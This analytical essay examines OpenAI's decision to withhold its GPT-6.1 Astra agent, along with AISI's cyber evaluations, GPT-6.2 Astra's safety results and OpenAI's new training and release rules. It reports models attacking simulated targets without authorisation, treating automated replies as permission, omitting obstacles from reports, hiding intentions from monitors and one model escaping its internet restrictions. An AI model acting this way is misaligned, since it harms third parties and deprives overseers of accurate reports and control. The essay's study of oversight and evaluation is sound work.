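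There is good reason not to rely on what agents say about themselves. In cyber evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, every model tested for out-of-scope actions attempted some. The models didn't reliably report these actions when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention them.

Developers can instead use ordinary software to log every tool call and compare the log with the agent's report. The log also shows whether the agent used a forbidden tool. It is less useful when the user never said whether an action was allowed, which will happen often when an agent works alone for hours.

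### Persistence and restraint

Jain presented the decision as a trade-off. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within scope against avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* likewise describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing it from doing anything unsafe or unauthorised.

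Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 of its tasks. In 80 of them there is a legitimate way round, and in the other 20 the only way round is to exceed its authority. Here is how four kinds of agent would do:

| Agent's response to an obstacle | Tasks given up needlessly | Unauthorised actions | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always carries on | 0 | 20 | 0 |
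| Judges correctly 90% of the time whether it may carry on | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Jain's trade-off is the choice between the first two rows. It applies to a model that can't tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, because training such a model to give up less will also make it overstep more. But a model with better judgement gives up less and oversteps less. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less restrained at the same time, which suggests that its training increased its tendency to continue without equally improving its judgement about when it may.

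Asking the user solves the problem in the last row but interrupts them, and OpenAI had built this model to need less human help. It would be reasonable to set the limit on unauthorised actions first, based on the harm they can do, and then make the agent as persistent as that limit allows. A user can usually retry a task that the agent abandoned, but may not be able to undo an unauthorised action.

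### The missing numbers

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work to the user. OpenAI hasn't said where the bar is, how many tests it ran, how often the model failed them or how serious the failures were. OpenAI publishes much more about models it releases. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its coding, and how it behaves when a search tool is broken. No such document seems to exist for GPT-6.1 Astra.

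Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the regression was, or whether it was more than chance. Comparing two models on rare failures takes many runs. If GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 1% of runs and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2%, OpenAI would need about 1,800 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 18,500 of each. OpenAI may well have run that many, or the differences may have been large enough to detect with far fewer.

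It is also unclear whether the bar is an absolute limit or a comparison with the previous model. With a comparison, if each model's failure rate can be 20% higher than the last without anyone noticing, then after five releases it will be about two and a half times what it was. A comparison also carries over any faults in the previous model, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale while OpenAI held back its successor.

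OpenAI seems to set a lower bar for using models inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe wherever they run but sets an "extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. ITPro points out that the recent incidents with rogue agents have come largely from internal evaluations rather than from customers, and that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Withholding the model therefore removed the risk to customers, but it may have done little to reduce the risk inside the company, where most of the known incidents occurred.

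### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

On the same day, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to replace. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Model | Runs in which it completed an attack on a simulated target outside the test's scope |
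|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Nobody had asked for these attacks. The figures count only attacks the model completed, so the share of runs with some unauthorised step may be higher.

The precision of these figures depends on the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% interval would then be 17% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its true rate could still be as high as 6%, about the same as Sol's. The results would therefore be fairly strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is worse than Sol, but not that Sol is worse than GPT-5.5.

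These percentages don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. The tests also drew on earlier incidents, so they put the model in situations where a failure was likely, while most people use it to write code or prepare spreadsheets.

The way AISI answered the model's questions also affects how to interpret the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real user might have said no. But many agents run unsupervised, and asking for permission protects nobody if the agent accepts approval from a source with no authority to give it. AISI also tried clearer instructions,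 which limited the model to a list of local systems. Even then, GPT-6 Astra carried out an occasional attack on a simulated target outside the list, so unclear instructions don't fully explain its behaviour.

AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake might attack because it thinks nothing is at stake, or hold back because it thinks someone is testing it, so the direction of the error is unknown. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, as saying the behaviour is still concerning because the model was uncertain and attacked even targets it had said were real.

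Converting AISI's 29.2% into a rate for ordinary use requires two figures that nobody has published: the share of runs that put the model in a situation like AISI's, and the share of attacks that would be stopped by the safeguards AISI switched off. Suppose the first is one in 100,000 and the second is 90%. The model would then complete an attack about once in 3.4 million runs, or twice a week at a million runs a day. If only one run in 10 million were like AISI's, with the same safeguards and volume, there would be about one attack a year. The rate depends far more on these two figures than on whether AISI's result is 20% or 40%.

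In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, but in AISI's simulations it was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an unauthorised attack. Both results can be correct because the situations differ. OpenAI may have trained the new model against the failures it already knew about, and AISI may have found others. A developer that relied on one set of tests could therefore conclude that it had made its model safer when a second set would suggest the opposite.

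### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI doesn't seem to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since September. It hoped to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it, and it planned to study why the failures had occurred. OpenAI sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes it as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers can use it in Codex and in ChatGPT's work features, and developers can use it through OpenAI's programming interface at prices 20% lower than before. It scored 62 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about five points more than GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was developed from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model.

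Its safety results are mixed, and one bears directly on the September decision. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on a test called "Blocker Deception", which presumably measures this.

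OpenAI thus withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its reports had become less truthful, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reports had also become less truthful in at least one way. One innocent explanation is that GPT-6.2 Astra's lapse may be much smaller, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than claiming to have done something one hasn't. Another is that OpenAI may have accepted the fault because the model had improved so much elsewhere. Without results for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, or whether OpenAI changed its standard.

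Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment to become harder and tests more misleading as models improve. He is partly right, because a model that fails as often as its predecessor but is used more does more harm. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at keeping its intentions out of the written reasoning that monitors read. Both changes weaken the evidence that its failure rate has not risen.

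A failure could also do more damage. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. A success typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had asked for these attacks, so the test measured the models' ability rather than their obedience. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network was small, had no security staff and contained a configuration mistake that helped the attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

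### New rules for training and release

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI began rewriting its rules for training, testing and releasing models. It published the first part on 29 September, the day after deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They don't cover deployment, either inside or outside the company.

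OpenAI wants staff to document the risks of a training run before it starts, ideally in a safety case. The document should cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment.** Staff check the training tasks and the programs that grade them, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. They also track how often it recognises tests, with thresholds that block the run.
- **Containment.** Staff repeatedly attack the isolated environment with versions of the model from the training run, to find gaps before the model does.
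- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for unauthorised actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Staff store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The document should also contain a dissent, in which someone imagines that the run has gone wrong and explains why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then all have to approve the run. Mowshowitz, who favours many veto points, would add the board and members of the technical staff.

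A written dissent is a good idea because people who prepare a safety case usually want the project to go ahead and tend to collect evidence in its favour. The value of the vetoes is harder to estimate. If each approver independently stopped half of all unsafe runs, the three together would stop seven in eight. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so a single misleading test result could lead all three to approve an unsafe run, which would be a common-cause failure.

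In November, OpenAI described a second set of gates, which do cover deployment: safety reviews before internal use and before release. At each of three stages, staff assess whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
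| Internal use | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and infrastructure | The model's alignment, controls on what it can do, live monitoring |
| External release | Whatever customers connect it to, including their own computers | The model's alignment and controls on what it can do |

The order makes sense because staff know least about a model's behaviour while they are still training it, so they rely on isolation. Once customers have the model, isolation is no longer possible and the model's behaviour matters more. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, overstepping and misreporting, are serious at that stage.

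The case for giving internal use the easier gate is less obvious. Internal use involves fewer users and closer monitoring, but a model with access to OpenAI's own code and infrastructure could do more harm in a single run than most customers' agents could. OpenAI is also vague about who decides. It says its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions, but not how often they will. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can reject the group's advice.

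IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's new controls can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. On 20 September, a model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The new control would have shortened this delay only if someone had decided to use it. After the incident, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

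### Comparison with other safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They are University of York researchers who write about frontier AI from the perspective of older safety-critical industries. Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a broader notion in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. Development includes training and adding safeguards, and deployment can mean a release limited to certain users or tasks.

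Buhl and colleagues count training as a decision that needs justifying, so OpenAI's September documents could be safety cases in their broader sense. The documents could not be safety cases for release as Feakins and colleagues define the term. Even if the guidelines had been in force all summer, they would not have governed the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The November reviews do cover release, but OpenAI has described a procedure for them rather than the argument that would make up a safety case.

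The two definitions suggest what a safety case for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed.

| Part of the case | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|
| The context: users, tools and permissions | The intended products, ChatGPT and Codex |
| The level of risk that is acceptable | An unspecified bar |
| Evidence | Two regressions compared with GPT-6 Astra, without results |
| The argument from the evidence to the conclusion | Short statements by Jain |

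OpenAI didn't need to write a safety case for a model it didn't release. But the same gaps would matter for a released model, because outsiders can test whether an argument is defensible only if they know how much risk the developer considers acceptable. OpenAI's September guidelines include an item on whether staff have accounted for all the remaining risk, but they don't appear to set a limit on that risk.

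Mowshowitz worries about what he calls the enumeration pattern, in which a team can complete a list of good practices and still have no reason to think that together they are enough. He calls the list a good aspiration and far better than current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The team would have to argue, for example, that containment stops a certain share of escapes, monitoring catches a certain share of the rest, the two don't fail for the same reason, and the remaining escapes are tolerable.

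OpenAI largely concedes the point. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new levels of capability bring unforeseen complexity. That is a fair description, and it would be unfair to criticize OpenAI simply for not giving a failure rate. Aircraft makers don't rely on one for their software either, but on a demanding process. However, that process has decades of good results behind it, and a regulator must approve the work. OpenAI's process is a few months old, and the company wrote it in response to its own incidents.

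These documents contain several parts of a safety case but don't yet meet the standard for safety cases elsewhere. They should still improve decisions inside the company, because a team that has to write down why it expects a training run to be safe, and the best case against that view, will find some mistakes it would otherwise have missed.

### The developer as judge

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks the company should not have been the one to decide. Having the best model on the market is profitable, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models and, after one of its agents accessed Australian government medical data, seems to have taken weeks to tell officials. Even if OpenAI keeps making sensible decisions, its competitors may not. Jackson wants a regulatory framework in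 which governments can assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Jackson is not convinced that OpenAI withheld the model to make its technology seem powerful, as some people will suspect. Jackson notes that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that there are signs investors have reacted badly to such news.

There are reasons to leave much of the judgement with the developer. Its staff have the training data, every intermediate version of the model and the logs of its internal use, and they can run thousands of tests before an outside body has arranged access. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's staff found the faults before any customer did, and they cancelled the launch the day before the company's annual developer conference. A government agency that lacked the staff to repeat the tests would mostly rely on the company's own report,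 and its approval could provide little assurance. US regulators' approval of the 737 MAX, for example, rested partly on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

But the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is weaker evidence for self-judgement than it looks, because commercial interest and safety largely favoured the same choice. An agent that misstates what it has done is a poor product. On television the next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that customers like but that endangers other people would be a harder test. Overstepping can be a fault of that kind, because an agent that ignores a restriction often gets the customer's job done.

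Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. A company that announces the models it rejects but doesn't publish its pass marks will look strict, even if other models it released barely passed.

AISI's evaluation is the best evidence here for outside testing. AISI, a public body with pre-release access, found a type of failure on which GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessor, although OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. AISI could report this but had no power to stop the release.

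OpenAI has since let some outsiders in. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
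- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

This is closer to a safety case than anything else OpenAI has announced, because each claim could turn out to be false and someone outside the company will examine it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

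Critics say the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

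Von Arx's complaint is serious because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. Another weakness is that the assessors' first assessments concern training and internal use, so none is likely to check whether a model that OpenAI is about to sell stays within scope and reports truthfully to its users.

OpenAI doesn't defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's call for international standards that would define good evidence and set minimum levels of rigour for safeguards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites its pause in training as a costly choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Such a body could stop a careless company from undercutting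 a careful one, but the developers would still be setting their own standards.

The dispute is over whether a developer's approval should be enough to release a model. Hardly anyone thinks a developer should have to release a model that it considers unsafe. A workable division would let the developer run most of the tests and veto any release, while an outside body set the limits, repeated a sample of the tests and held its own veto. GPT-6.1 Astra would still not have been released under this arrangement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have had to justify to the outside body accepting less complete reports in November after rejecting less truthful ones in September.
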